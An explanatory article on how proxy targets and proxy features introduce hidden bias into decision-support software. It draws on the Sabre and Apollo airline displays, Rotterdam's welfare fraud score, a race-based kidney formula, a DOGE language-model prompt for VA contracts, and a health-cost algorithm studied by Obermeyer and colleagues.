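# Proxies for human concepts in decision-support software, and the hidden bias they cause

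## What is a proxy, and why does decision-support software need one?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, ranking, flag or recommendation and leaves the formal decision to that person. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices, employers and armed forces use such systems. Their staff often need to know things that no database records, such as how ill a patient is, whether a claimant is lying, or how well an applicant would do the job. Developers therefore have the software compute something that a database does record, such as medical bills or arrests, and use the result as a proxy, or stand-in, for what staff need to know. A proxy seldom fits every group equally well, and the output is biased against the groups it fits worse, even if no one intended it.

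### Sabre and Apollo

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used an early case from airline booking in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), a paper whose definitions researchers still use.

In the 1980s most Americans who flew bought their tickets from travel agents, who looked up flights on terminals linked to a computer reservation system. American Airlines owned one such system, Sabre, and United Air Lines owned another, Apollo. According to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the two systems handled 70% of the domestic revenue that agents booked.

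Suppose a client wanted to fly from Newark to Reno. The database might hold dozens of ways to make the trip, but a screen had room for about seven lines, so somebody had to write a rule for which trips were better and should come first. Airline schedules don't record which flight is best. Friedman and Nissenbaum report that the programmers encoded it partly as "all segments on one carrier", meaning that the traveller never changes airline. Trips that combined two airlines therefore ranked lower and often missed the first screen, from which agents made about 90% of their bookings.

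Single-airline service was a sensible proxy. The US Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) accepts that travellers usually prefer to stay with one airline, and that an airline normally times its own connecting flights to meet. But good timing already shortens the journey, so a display that ranks by total travel time will put most single-airline trips near the top anyway. An extra preference for them changes the ranking mainly when the single-airline trip is worse. Reno Air gave the Department an example in which an agent asked the Apollo system for a trip from Newark to Reno after 12:30 p.m. Apollo listed seventeen single-airline connections above a connection between an American flight and a Reno Air flight, which arrived earlier than all seventeen and more than four hours earlier than nine of them.

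Large airlines with many flights through a hub gained, and the US airlines that owned the reservation systems were all of this kind. Frontier Airlines lost. It flew jets to Denver, a United hub, in competition with a commuter airline that flew turboprops under United's code. Apollo's ranking counted a connection from the turboprop to United as staying with one airline, and a connection from Frontier's jet to United as switching airlines.

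This was probably not an accident. Before 1984 the owners needed no proxy, because their systems simply listed the owner's flights first. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buying airline tickets requires a sharp eye for computer 'bias'* described how American's flights dominated Sabre's first screen, and noted that the trade already called this "bias". In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, forbade the systems to rank flights by the identity of the airline. The owners could still choose criteria that looked neutral but matched the way they ran their own routes. The Department later cited internal documents from American which showed that ranking by travel time tended to push American's flights down the list. This could explain why American had asked for rival systems to rely on travel time less. No Sabre display used the single-airline preference when the Department reviewed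 its rules in 1991–92, but by 1997 every Sabre display of North American services did.

Travel agents could have worked around the ranking, since Apollo offered another display a few keystrokes away. The Department answered that defence by saying that agents are "often pressed for time". An agent with a client waiting mostly took what came up first. This habit is close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Clients never saw the screen, but the agents' trade association complained about Apollo's displays, so the effect was visible to people who looked for it.

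The current US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), allows a ranking to favour particular airlines if a notice at the top of the results discloses it. The notice must cover any factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity", unless the user selects the factor or it comes from a corporate travel contract. The word "indirectly" matters because, after the Board banned the direct use of carrier identity, the owners turned to factors indirectly related to it.

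### The basic terms

The vocabulary for discussing proxies comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things like intelligence or political ideology. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that software developers have mostly not used this vocabulary, and so tend to confuse what they want to know with the number they have.

A *construct* is a concept, such as how good a teacher is, that people want to know about but must infer because nobody can observe it directly. *Operationalisation* is the choice of what to record and compute to turn the construct into a number or category. Many US school districts, for example, operationalise teacher quality as the change in pupils' test scores. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that people use in place of something unrecorded, as when a researcher uses income to measure someone's social and economic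 standing.

A *label* is the recorded answer that a model learns from and that its makers usually test it against. For a spam filter, the label is a user's click on the "spam" button. Labels can be proxies too. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes COMPAS as a decision support tool for judges and parole officers. COMPAS scores the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, and its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, and many crimes lead to no arrest, so the label can differ from whether the defendant actually committed another crime.

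Using a proxy involves two separate assumptions, and it helps to write them down. Let *s* be a person's social and economic standing, *i* their actual income, and *î* the income that appears in the records. Whoever uses recorded income as the measure of standing assumes, in the simplest case, that

s = i and i = î

Either half can fail. An artist with a large inheritance and few sales has a higher standing than her income suggests, so *i* does not reflect *s*. Jacobs and Wallach, citing a Human Rights Watch report, describe the other failure in Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system added up the wages paid into a claimant's account during a one-month window that began when the claim was submitted. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. Better bookkeeping would fix the Universal Credit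 error but would not help the artist, because her income record is already correct.

### Two kinds of proxy

People who write about biased software use the word "proxy" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A *proxy target* is the recorded quantity that a system computes or predicts in place of the construct. For example, a hospital wants to know which patients need the most care, but someone chose to have its software predict which patients will cost the most.

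A *proxy feature* is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. The law forbids or limits unequal treatment based on these characteristics. In a city where people of different races live in different districts, a postcode is a proxy feature for race. Usually it is in the data only because it is part of the address.

In Simon and colleagues' summary, Solon Barocas, a scholar of information science, and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst list the definition of the target and data points that correlate strongly with membership of a group as separate ways in which bias enters a machine-learning system. The two problems need different repairs. Deleting a data point such as the postcode does not fix a system that predicts cost when the hospital asked about need.

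A badly chosen proxy target builds a disadvantage for one group into the answers that the model learns to reproduce. Proxy features then let the model reproduce that disadvantage in its predictions about individual people, even after the designers have removed race or sex from the data.

The single-airline preference in Sabre and Apollo stood in for the quality of a trip in the ranking score. It also carried information about which airline was selling the trip, which the Board had barred the systems from using. An airline's identity is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law, but the 1984 rule treated it much like one for ranking flights.

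### What "bias" means here

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. On their account, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A random glitch that denies one applicant a loan is unfair to her, but it isn't bias because it doesn't consistently affect the same people or groups. A regular error that harms nobody is systematic but not unfair, so it isn't bias either.

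Statisticians use the word "bias" differently, with no moral content. Jacobs and Wallach explain it with a ruler. If a person's true height is *h*, each reading is *h + e*, where *e* is the error from, for example, holding the ruler at an angle or misreading a mark. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*, and the ruler is unbiased. If they average something else, the mean stays wrong however many readings are taken. The errors can also depend on who is being measured. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, so anyone who trusted the profiles would overestimate the average height difference between the sexes.

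Statistical bias and unfairness can occur separately. A tape measure that adds a centimetre to everybody's height is statistically biased, but it still ranks people correctly by height. Unfairness without statistical bias is more troubling because the usual checks will not reveal it. Statistical bias is error in a particular quantity, so checking for it does not show whether that quantity was the right one to use. The airline databases recorded whether two flights had the same carrier, and those entries could all have been correct, but the ranking was unfair because it should not have relied on them. Similarly, a model can predict cost with no average error for any group and still be an unfair guide to need.

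So when the makers of a system say that it is unbiased, it is worth asking *with respect to what*.

### Three sources of bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by where it comes from.

*Preexisting bias* comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the software. Its source may be society at large or an individual with influence over the design, and it usually enters without anyone intending it. *Technical bias* arises when designers solve technical problems, as they work within the limits of their hardware or use an algorithm outside the setting it was written for. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, often long after the design is finished, because knowledge or values have changed or because the real users differ from those the designers had in mind. For example, educational software that rewards competition can disadvantage pupils who grew up in a culture that values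 cooperation.

The categories overlap in practice. The owners wanted to favour their own flights before any code was written, and the order of the list mattered so much because the hardware limited the screen to seven lines.

Proxies belong mainly to one subtype of technical bias, which Friedman and Nissenbaum call the "formalization of human constructs". They say it occurs when designers quantify the qualitative, make the continuous discrete, or formalise the nonformal. Their example is a legal expert system, a program made of rules written down by experts, which advises defendants on plea bargains. In a plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. Friedman and Nissenbaum object that the designers of such a program assume they can state the law unambiguously, and that the program leaves no room for human interpretation in context.

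Good advice on a plea deal depends on how likely a conviction is, and that may depend on whether a jury will believe the main witness. A clerk can't type a witness's believability into a form, so the author of the rules might ask instead for the number of witnesses, or for whether the witness has a criminal record. The author also needs a scale for the strength of the evidence, say from one to five, and a cut-off above which the program recommends the deal. A judge's habit of going easier on a defendant who supports a family has to be written as a rule with conditions or left out. A defendant whose case depends on something left out gets advice that would suit somebody else. If such defendants come mostly from one group, perhaps because the author knew little about how its members live, the error is systematic and the program is biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's full sense.

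This imagined program has no training data. Hand-written rules can produce a skew without historical records, though the common explanation that biased software learned from a prejudiced past is often right. Roel Dobbe and colleagues (2019), whom Simon and colleagues cite, warn that work on fairness in machine learning has concentrated on preexisting bias and paid too little attention to technical and emergent bias.

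### Why not measure the thing itself?

Some constructs, such as the quality of a teacher or the social standing of a family, cannot be measured directly. Others lie in the future. A judge who has to decide today about release cannot wait two years to see whether the defendant commits another crime. Sometimes a direct measurement is possible but costs too much. A hospital could have a doctor examine every patient to find out who needs extra care, but it will not pay for that, so it buys software that uses the billing records it already has.

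There is also no clear line between a proxy and a "real" measurement. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to count shoes or hair. For somebody who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may be the relevant measure. These choices are harmless in most settings but can matter a great deal in others, such as seat design. The gap between the recorded quantity and the construct varies from one measurement to another and from person to person.

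Software can sometimes avoid using a proxy by asking the person concerned. For example, the current airline rule requires a flight search to give prominence to the options that best satisfy the criteria the user has selected, such as the lowest fare or the fewest stops. This works for flights because travellers know what they want and have no reason to lie about it. It would not work for detecting benefits fraud, because claimants who are committing fraud have a reason to lie.

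The regulator needed proxies too. In 1996 the Department of Transportation proposed regulating the concept itself, by requiring every display to be "rationally related to consumer preferences". Its immediate concern was the Apollo reservation system, which gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the time the traveller had requested. Slow trips with a change of plane therefore often appeared above faster ones without a change, and Alaska Airlines estimated that this could cost it $15 million a year. Several parties, including some airlines with no stake in any reservation system, replied that "consumer preferences" was too vague to be useful. The Department deferred that proposal and adopted a rule that a programmer could implement, which required each system either to list flights without a change of plane ahead of connections or to make total travel time a significant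 factor in choosing which flights to show.

Travel time is a better proxy for what travellers want than closeness to a requested departure time. But when reservation systems ranked nonstop flights by travel time, airlines submitted schedules with unrealistically short flight times, until the systems' operators agreed to stop ranking them that way.

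## How does a human concept become a number or a category in a program?

Developers of decision-support systems have to turn a concept into something a program can compute, as the airline regulator had to do with "consumer preferences". This takes roughly seven steps. They choose a concept, define it, pick indicators, code the indicators as numbers, weight them, set a threshold and decide what to display. In practice they go back and forth between the steps, and part of the concept can get lost at each one.

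Outsiders rarely see the whole sequence, but they have seen most of it in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its source code after long negotiations. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city refused to release the training data but accidentally sent them the records, without names, in a file of charts.

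### Rotterdam's fraud score

The city told the journalists that it wanted to find changes in people's finances or living situation quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. That concept is roughly "whose file is out of date?", but the labels used to train the model were harsher. The model learned from people whom the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". By the city's own account, many violations come from a law that requires recipients to report small changes immediately, through a process that many of them don't understand. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the label put these honest mistakes in the same category as deliberate fraud. Because the data did not distinguish the two, no later step could separate them.

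The city then fed 315 variables into the model. Some were plain facts, such as age, the length of the person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city, and whether they played a sport. Another 54 were caseworkers' judgements, such as how well someone could convince and influence others. Much of this looks like information the welfare department kept to help people find work. The journalists give the example of a note that a woman's clothing, make-up or hairstyle is unsuitable for a job application, which may matter to an employer but has no obvious link to fraud. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have spotted the model's racial and gender bias before using it if it had examined the model's categories against the history of the Dutch welfare system.

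The program discarded nearly all the content of caseworkers' written remarks. In the field for general observations, any text became a 1 and a blank became a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" and "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used in a fraud model, so a caseworker who recorded a client's low self-esteem to get her help may have unknowingly raised her risk score. Braun and colleagues found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to receive comments in fields such as "attitude", and that the missing comments slightly raised the score for one migrant profile they tested.

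Another field stored the person's language as one of 265 numerical codes. Half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city could not say what 0 meant. The model used the code anyway, and people with code 0 made up a larger share of the high-risk group than of the data as a whole.

In a hand-written scoring rule, the author decides how much each indicator counts, but in Rotterdam the training process determined this. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data and produced a value. Training built each new tree to correct for errors of the trees before it, and the program combined the values into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody specified how much being a woman should add to the score, and the effect varied from person to person because it depended on the other 314 variables. To estimate it, Braun and colleagues made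 two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. The model flagged people 1.25 times as often when they were listed as female. When the researchers did the same with all the variables for Dutch proficiency, the model flagged people 2.22 times as often when they were listed as having poor Dutch rather than good Dutch.

These weights came from 12,707 past investigations, and the people investigated were not representative. About half had broken a rule, whereas the city's random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases. Only 52 were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. Yet age affected the score more than any other variable, and younger people received higher scores.

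In WIRED's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a 61-year-old recipient named Pepita Ceelie enters her details into a reconstruction of the system. Her score starts at 0.3483, that of an imaginary average person. Having no plan to find work raises it to 0.4174, and twenty years in the same home lowers it to 0.3891. Living outside the centre brings it back above 0.4, and changing the gender from male to female raises it to 0.5123. After she enters her divorce and an adult son who doesn't live with her, the score is 0.643, which counts as high risk. Each variable's effect depends on the others, so the size of each change depends partly on the order in which she enters her answers. The city investigated her in 2015, and again in 2021 after the algorithm selected her, and found no wrongdoing either time.

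Rotterdam treated the top 10% of scores as high risk. This cut-off depends on rank, so it would flag the same number of people in a year when nobody cheated. It also means that a small difference in score can decide whether someone is treated as high risk. The journalists placed a typical 30-year-old man at position 16,815 on the list of 30,000. Investigation became likely above position 27,000. Changing the man to a woman adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, and the end of a long relationship adds 3,267. This puts her at 26,758, just below the line. Trouble paying her bills adds another 1,959 and puts her over it. These positions are approximate, because Braun and colleagues had to simulate the full list from the average and spread of scores that the city gave them.

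Officials received a ranking, which shows neither the reason for a person's position nor its margin of error. That margin was wide, as the city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 out of 100 cases, the model might find them in about 32, so roughly two in three of the people it flagged would have broken no rule. Accenture had nevertheless advertised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center.

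The journalists could not test whether the groups with higher scores actually broke the rules more often, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes. The city accepted their general finding and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It changed the variables four times and suspended the model in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam had also written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but said it had never run the code.

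### The measurement model and its validity

Jacobs and Wallach call the rule that links a construct to data a *measurement model*. For Rotterdam, let *f* = 1 mean that a person commits deliberate fraud, and *v̂* = 1 that investigators recorded a violation. Given a person's data *x*, the score estimates

P(v̂ = 1 | x, investigated)

but anyone who takes it for the person's risk of fraud reads it as

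P(f = 1 | x)

The two are equal if investigators record every violation and nothing else, every violation is deliberate, and the people the city investigated resemble everyone else with the same data. The city's remarks about its reporting rules contradict the assumption that every violation is deliberate. The gap between the 21% in random checks and the half in the training data makes it doubtful that the people investigated resembled the rest.

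Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measurement is *reliable*, meaning that it stays the same when the construct has not changed. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and about 30% of the variables changed between the 2017–18 and 2020–21 versions, so a recipient's score could change even if their circumstances had not.

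They then divide construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, into seven parts. Applied to "fraud risk" in Rotterdam, they look like this:

| Part of validity | What it asks | "Fraud risk" in Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | An adult son who lives elsewhere should not make his mother a likelier fraudster. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Fraud requires intent, and the label ignored intent. |
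| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | The city's auditor faulted it for not checking whether its algorithms beat the human methods they replaced. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other concept? | The score rose with poor Dutch and money trouble, a pattern that analysts can test for statistically. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? | A good score should predict, for example, how much money a recipient had concealed. |
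| Hypothesis | Does it behave as theory says the concept should? | Clearer reporting rules should reduce mistakes much more than deliberate fraud. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Investigators searched laundry and counted toothbrushes in the homes of people who were struggling already. |

Validity is a matter of degree, so no single test can establish it. Convergent validity, which is how well a measure agrees with other measures of the same concept, can even mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably correlate with other reoffending scores that also count arrests as crimes, which would show only that the scores share an assumption.

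### When people dispute the concept

Some concepts have several conflicting meanings, and Jacobs and Wallach call such concepts "essentially contested". The fraud example has so far left this problem out by assuming that everyone knows what fraud is and that the only difficulty is measuring it. Some schools of measurement refuse to measure a contested concept until people agree on a single meaning. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that developers state which meaning they used, because otherwise a disagreement about values looks like a technical disagreement about formulas.

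The main example is fairness itself. Journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that Black and white defendants with high scores were equally likely to reoffend. Both sides could be right about the numbers, since they disagreed about what fairness requires.

"Fraud" raises a related problem because the word both describes an act and condemns it. Ceelie's brother sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, but whether failing to report it would wrong the city depends on what people think a welfare recipient owes the public. WIRED reports that Rotterdam has since relaxed its rules on money from friends and family, and now lets adults live together without affecting their benefits. The same conduct could therefore be a violation one year and lawful a few years later. In a model trained on the older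 cases, the old judgement would still count as a fact about the person. Somebody has to decide which conduct deserves suspicion, and the people affected will find that decision hard to challenge if it is built into a label.

### How teams choose

Teams seldom make these choices all at once or think of them as moral. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of "leads", people with poor credit who wanted a loan. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

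Some staff thought that a good lead was one with a good salary, and others that it was one who wanted a car the dealer had in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality came to mean that the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers had different approval processes, so the thing to predict became each dealer's decision. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in approvals, and found that it had them for only about a tenth of its leads, as ranges that different suppliers had cut at different points. Then the business analysts offered a piece of trade wisdom, that approval was much likelier above a score of 500. This made the problem simpler, since the team no longer needed to reconcile most of the ranges. The chain now ran

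quality → financeability → dealer's decision → credit score → credit score above 500

Even this target was too hard to predict. Many leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the line, and the best models did little better than chance. CarCorp halted the project.

Each step made some sense, but together the steps changed who would have benefited. Under the plan to match leads with dealers, a person with a score of 480 could still have gone to the dealer most likely to say yes. With the 500 cut-off, CarCorp might not have sent that person to any dealer. But matching would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice, whereas the cut-off might have introduced dealers to customers they used to overlook, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was simply fairer. The staff did not openly debate these effects. They settled on the cut-off because of the available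 data, the cost of buying more and the difficulty of the prediction.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found a similar pattern when they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. The interviewees started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, rather than starting from a concept and collecting data to fit it, as in textbooks on measurement. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

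The data scientists weighed five things: whether the target was valid, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, whether it would carry over to other places, and what it would cost. They were more willing to compromise on validity than on prediction. One went ahead with a project only if the model's AU-ROC was at least 0.7. AU-ROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people compromise less on prediction because it is measured by a single number, while a case for validity has to combine several kinds of evidence.

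When a target failed, the interviewees had five ways to rework it:

- *Piggybacking* means borrowing a formulation from earlier work. A developer of essay-scoring software adopted the field's usual measure of accuracy and got a model that almost never gave the top mark, though some students rewrote an essay dozens of times to reach it.
- *Composing* means combining several outcomes. One data scientist wanted to measure students' "work ethic", so he or she predicted school grades from standardised test scores and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic.
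- *Swapping* means changing the outcome. A researcher who was predicting complications of diabetes moved from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict.
- *Bridging* means using a cheap outcome and checking it against a better one where that exists. One team used pupils' performance on an early software lesson in place of a reading test, and compared the two in the few schools that had test results.
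- *Refining* means adjusting the definition. A data scientist and veterinary clinicians revised the rules for labelling animal diseases 20 to 30 times, and accepted that about 10% of diseases would still have the wrong label.

The "work ethic" measure shows that a weak proxy can look plausible. A student who works nights to support a family, or who has been ill, will also have lower grades than their test scores predict. Students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework, which is some support for the measure. The predictions also matched who later stayed on and graduated, but a student with a night job may also drop out, so this doesn't show whether the measure reflects work ethic or circumstances.

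Several interviewees accepted a rough target because little depended on it, but said they would be stricter with university admissions, for example, or a model for use in a clinic. One gave up a model for finding patients at risk of coeliac disease after realising that doctors had only tested people who already looked ill. The model predicted the test results well, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The study interviewed only fifteen people, from the researchers' own professional networks, so it cannot show how common such caution is.

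### A category written by hand: race in the kidney formula

In Rotterdam, training set the weights, but medical researchers once wrote a weight for race directly into a formula for estimating kidney function. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring GFR directly requires injecting a tracer and taking samples over several hours. Laboratories therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, and call the result eGFR.

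People with more muscle produce more creatinine, even if their kidneys are healthy. In *A More Accurate Method To Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate from Serum Creatinine*, Andrew Levey and colleagues (1999) found that Black participants had a higher measured GFR than white participants with the same creatinine level. They attributed this to greater average muscle mass and multiplied their formula's estimate for Black patients by 1.18. A 2009 formula used 1.159.

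The multiplier was meant to improve accuracy, and it did bring the average estimate closer to the measurements in the original study. But the program received only a yes or no for "Black", so it applied the same multiplier to a slight elderly Black woman and a muscular young Black man, and it treated people of mixed ancestry as either Black or not Black.

The multiplier mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20. With the 2009 formula, a patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 scored 20.9 if recorded as Black, and did not qualify until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.3.

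In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that does not use race. The national transplant network then banned race-based formulas for its waiting list, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients who would have qualified earlier and credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant* (2024) that more than 14,300 patients had been credited with an average of two years of waiting time, and that more than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

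The estimate still had errors after race was removed. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Lesley Inker and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2009 formula overestimated the GFR of Black participants by a median of 3.7 units. The new creatinine formula underestimates it by 3.6 and overestimates that of other participants by 3.9. The errors were smaller when the researchers added cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle. Adding it compensated for the weakness of creatinine as an indicator better than including race had.

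### A concept written as a prompt

A developer can now skip most of this work by describing a concept in ordinary words to a large language model, a program that produces text in response to written instructions. In 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, did this to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel, which he called "munchable". ProPublica obtained his code and instructions and described them in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025).

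The model had instructions to spare contracts "directly supporting patient care" and to mark a contract as "munchable" if it related to diversity programmes, covered work that the VA's own employees could easily do, or provided "soft services" such as data management and case management. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract.

The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts munchable, including contracts for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, analysing blood samples for a VA study, and providing tools to measure and improve nursing care. Some of these labels were arguably correct under the prompt's wording, since a sequencing machine does not treat anybody directly. The prompt's definition used closeness to direct patient care as a proxy for whether a contract helped veterans. Other errors came from the model. It valued more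 than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth about $35,000. It also had to judge which work the VA's staff could take over, without any information about the staff. The engineer told ProPublica that mistakes were made and that nobody should simply follow his code's output. The VA said that its employees reviewed the contracts before cancelling any.

Anyone can read a prompt, unlike Rotterdam's 500 trees, and object to "soft services". But reading it does not show how the model applies the words. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's seven parts of validity to review research on language models as judges, mostly of text quality. It cites experiments by Hu and colleagues in which models often applied a criterion differently from how the prompt defined it. The models also mixed up separate criteria, such as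 fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Feuer and colleagues found that models gave some criteria more weight than others without any instruction to do so, which means a developer who writes the definition may still not control the weights.

Researchers usually defend these judges by showing that their scores correlate with those of human annotators. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the human scores are an unreliable standard, because studies often define their criteria vaguely or not at all. When annotators are unsure how to apply a criterion, the correlation can be misleadingly high. In one widely used set of news summaries, the original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider whether individual sentences were "well-written and grammatically correct". Three later studies tested language models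 against those ratings. One wrote its own definition of fluency and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but told the model that one star meant "disfluency", a term for interruptions in speech. The third gave no definition and asked the model either to choose the more fluent summary or to give a score from 1 to 10.

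## How does a flawed stand-in turn into a skew against one group?

Annotators who are unsure what "fluency" means will give some wrong ratings, and a model trained on those ratings will be less accurate. These mistakes may affect all groups equally and so put none at a disadvantage. *Label bias*, by contrast, is error in the labels that differs systematically between groups, and it can make a system unfair even if the model reproduces its labels perfectly.

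### Error that depends on the group

Let Y* be the construct, such as how ill a patient is, and let Y be the proxy target, such as what the patient's care costs. Let G be the patient's group. Suppose a hospital runs a programme for people with many chronic conditions and admits anyone whose care costs at least $4,900 a year.

Imagine first that each condition costs $1,000 to treat, and that billing accidents add or subtract $1,000 with equal probability, whatever the patient's group. If *e* is the accidental part, then

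Y = 1,000 × Y* + e

Someone with four conditions has recorded costs of either $3,000 or $5,000, and so is admitted half the time. Someone with five has costs of $4,000 or $6,000, and is also admitted half the time. The error makes the programme worse at separating people who are ill enough from people who aren't. But if two groups each have 100 people at every count from one to ten conditions, the programme will admit about 600 from each. Training a model on many patients reduces this problem, because the random errors cancel out in the averages it learns.

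Now remove the accidents and let the cost of treating a condition depend on the group. Care costs $1,000 per condition in group A but only $700 in group B, perhaps because people in B live further from a clinic and see a doctor less often. If *c(G)* is the cost per condition, then

Y = c(G) × Y*

and a person gets in if

Y* ≥ 4,900 / c(G)

The right-hand side is 4.9 for group A and 7 for group B. Conditions are counted in whole numbers, so members of A need five to get in and members of B need seven.

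| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per condition | $1,000 | $700 |
| Conditions needed to get in | 5 | 7 |
| People admitted, out of 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Average number of conditions among those admitted | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| People admitted if the hospital filled the same 1,000 places by illness | 500 | 500 |

The two groups are equally ill. Even if the model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar, the cost rule gives people in A with five conditions 100 places that would otherwise go to people in B with six. The harm falls on people near the threshold, since someone with ten conditions gets in from either group.

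The same skew appears among people with equal scores. At a predicted cost of $7,000, a person in group A has seven conditions, while a person in group B has ten.

A better algorithm could not reduce this skew, because the model already predicts the proxy perfectly. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues call the Oracle Test, in which developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy without error and ask what would still worry them about using it.

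Which group loses also depends on how the score is used. Group B loses here because a high score brings help. If a high score brought an investigation instead, the same under-recording would protect group B.

### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes like this one, called "high-risk care management", and use commercial software to choose patients for them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm, which affected millions of patients, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs and turned the prediction into a risk score.

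According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the people in the study were patients of a large teaching hospital and had commercial insurance or Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The researchers had the patients' health records as well as their scores, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were.

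At the score where patients were automatically identified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, according to a summary by NIHCM, a US health care research foundation. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than white patients with the same score, and worse results for anaemia and cholesterol. These measures matter because a count of illnesses is itself a proxy, and a doctor who sees a patient less often will diagnose fewer illnesses.

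The cause was the same as in the worked example. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal access to care, which leads the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Spending on Black patients was also more often for emergencies, such as complications of diabetes, so the same bill could reflect worse health.

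Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation assumes an ideal selection, in which Black and white patients at the cut-off are equally ill. Training the model on a different label would not by itself produce this result.

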